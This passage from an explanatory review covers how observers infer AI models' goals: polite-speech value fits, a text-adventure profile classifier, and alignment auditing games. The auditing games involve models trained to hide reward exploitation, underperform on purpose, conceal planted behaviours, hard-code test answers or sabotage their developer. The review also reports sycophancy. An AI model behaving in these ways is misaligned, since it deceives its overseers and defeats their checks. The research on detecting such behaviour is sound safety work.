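### Goals written into the prompt

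Prompting is an easier way to set a goal. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The speaker chooses among eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

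The model assumes that the speaker follows the exponential rule and values each remark as a weighted sum of three things:

- how accurately it conveys the speaker's real opinion
- how good an opinion it conveys, which makes the listener feel better
- how well it shows the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project

The researchers inferred the three weights and the projected balance from multiple-choice answers by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all since superseded. As a check, they told the models to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. The inferred values generally moved in the expected direction. Telling the models to be informative increased the inferred weight on accuracy, while telling them to be kind reduced it and shifted the projected balance towards kindness.

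However, the instruction to be kind mainly raised the estimated weight on how the speaker appears, rather than the weight on the listener's feelings. Murthy and colleagues interpret this as a sign of sycophancy. It could also be an identification problem, because a kind remark serves both motives and the fitting procedure may attribute it to the wrong one. The prompts didn't specify numerical weights, so the estimates can't be checked against true values.

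The fitted model predicted held-out answers with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameter values. Random values are a weak baseline, and the held-out answers came from the same combinations of models and prompts as the answers used for fitting. Each answer was also a single choice with no later decisions to plan for.

*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2025) provides the clearest sequential test. Llama 3.1-8B played a text adventure on a grid of 100 rooms, deciding at each step where to go and how to respond to people and objects. The prompt gave the model one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems". These were moral outlooks from *Dungeons & Dragons*, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil", rather than expectations about what would happen.

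Starace and Soule trained neural networks on labelled runs to recognise each profile and tested them on other runs, rather than inverting the agent's choices. The networks' inputs were the agent's actions, descriptions of its surroundings and the questions it asked. The networks identified the motivation 98 to 100 percent of the time, but the moral outlook only 34.0 percent of the time, where guessing would get 11 percent. The number of categories doesn't fully explain this difference, because the predictions recovered 97 percent of the available information about motivations but only 16 percent of that about moral outlooks.

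This is partly because the game contained good tests of motivation. For example, an agent seeking wealth should take a heavy golden idol, and an agent in a hurry should leave it. But an agent that helps a stranger may be acting from compassion, duty or a wish to keep the balance between good and evil. The game could also give neighbouring moral outlooks the same score for a response, so some encounters couldn't distinguish between them.

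The agent's questions also made its motivations easier to recognise. An agent that asks what a sceptre is worth has nearly said that it wants wealth, so the result for motivations doesn't come from actions alone.

The moral labels may be unreliable. Starace and Soule kept only runs that scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for consistency with the assigned profile. In one of their examples, a warden offers a "chaotic evil" agent power over helpless prisoners, and the agent reports the abuse to higher authorities. This response scored 0.9. If the agent was pursuing values from its original training instead of those in the prompt, the result of a perfect inference method would not have matched the label.

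### What training data and internal evidence add

A model's developer can examine more than its choices. In auditing games, researchers plant a goal or habit in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites a game in which investigators couldn't identify deliberately underperforming models from their outputs alone.

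Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave an AI investigator the same challenge as the human teams, and it uncovered the hidden goal. The investigator could chat with the model, analyse data and examine the model's internal activity. In one example, the internal evidence suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, a candidate that might not have been on an observer's list. The investigator then confirmed this by testing the model's behaviour.

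Sheshadri and colleagues compared the usefulness of different tools more systematically. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. Some tools used a second AI model to write varied inputs.

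| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with varied inputs | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of a reply, with varied inputs | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's text, but they also gave the investigator indirect access to its training data. About half of the models had learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it, and having these models continue raw text worked especially well. One behaviour was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When the investigator had a model with this behaviour write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies.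 With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, and none of the internal tools helped.

Internal evidence helped more in some other cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 with a tool that lists concepts active inside the network, and 14 with one that describes internal activity in words. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The concept-listing tool gave relevant evidence, pointing to programming inputs and outputs, but the investigator still didn't guess the behaviour.

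Internal activity may also contain no trace of a secret when an investigator looks. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret knowledge. An investigator may do better with an indirect task that requires the knowledge. Cywiński and colleagues also report that a side effect of training made methods that examine internal activity unrealistically effective on one kind of model, so researchers who plant a secret have to check that they haven't made it too easy to find.

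The investigator in these games can choose each question after seeing the last answer, as a developer can when setting an agent's next task. But the games are a limited test of the inversion, because most of the planted behaviours are conversational habits that require little planning. The investigator can also name a habit correctly without learning how much the model would give up for it.

### From the tested setting to a new one

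An inferred goal is most useful if it predicts what an agent will do in situations the observer hasn't seen. Starace and Soule tested part of this by applying their classifiers, without retraining, to other language models playing the same game with the same profiles.

| Model playing the game | Motivation identified | Moral outlook identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (used for training) | about 100% | 34% |
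| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11% |

Random guessing would get 25 percent for motivation. The new models played their roles about as coherently as the original, but they wrote differently. The classifiers had evidently learned some of the original model's style along with the signs of its goals. They labelled 99 percent of the Llama 3.3-70B runs "lawful good". A method based on the consequences of actions should depend less on wording, but Starace and Soule didn't test one.

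How well the auditing tools worked also depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models that learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human and an AI investigator correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag two harmless ones. Labelling the models at random would get all five right one time in 32. But the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their aims, so the result may not apply to a model that hides them.

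The studies that recovered rewards from text also tested those rewards by using them to train a model. On a second set of prompts, Joselowitz and colleagues found that the smaller model's share of toxic outputs fell from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, compared with 6.7 percent after training with the true reward. In Beigi and colleagues' test, GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's replies to those of the model under study in 46 to 49 percent of comparisons, so the two were nearly equal.

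These results show that the recovered reward can reproduce similar behaviour on similar tasks. They don't show what the model under study would do if its actions had different consequences. The new model's training may also correct or exaggerate errors in the reward.

A closer test of the inversion would use a sequence of decisions and a known trade-off. A developer could train a coding agent with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.01 per minute, then show an observer only the agent's choices about when to stop checking. If the observer infers a penalty of 0.015 per minute, the developer could offer the agent the eight-minute check from the earlier example, which is worth running only if the penalty is below 0.0125 per minute. The agent should run the check if it has the trained penalty and skip it if it has the inferred one.

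The inferred cost fails the test if the agent runs the check. If the agent skips it and keeps choosing as the observer predicts across many new tasks, the inferred cost describes the agent better than the reward that trained it. An observer who only compared 0.015 with 0.01 would have counted the inference as a failure in both cases.
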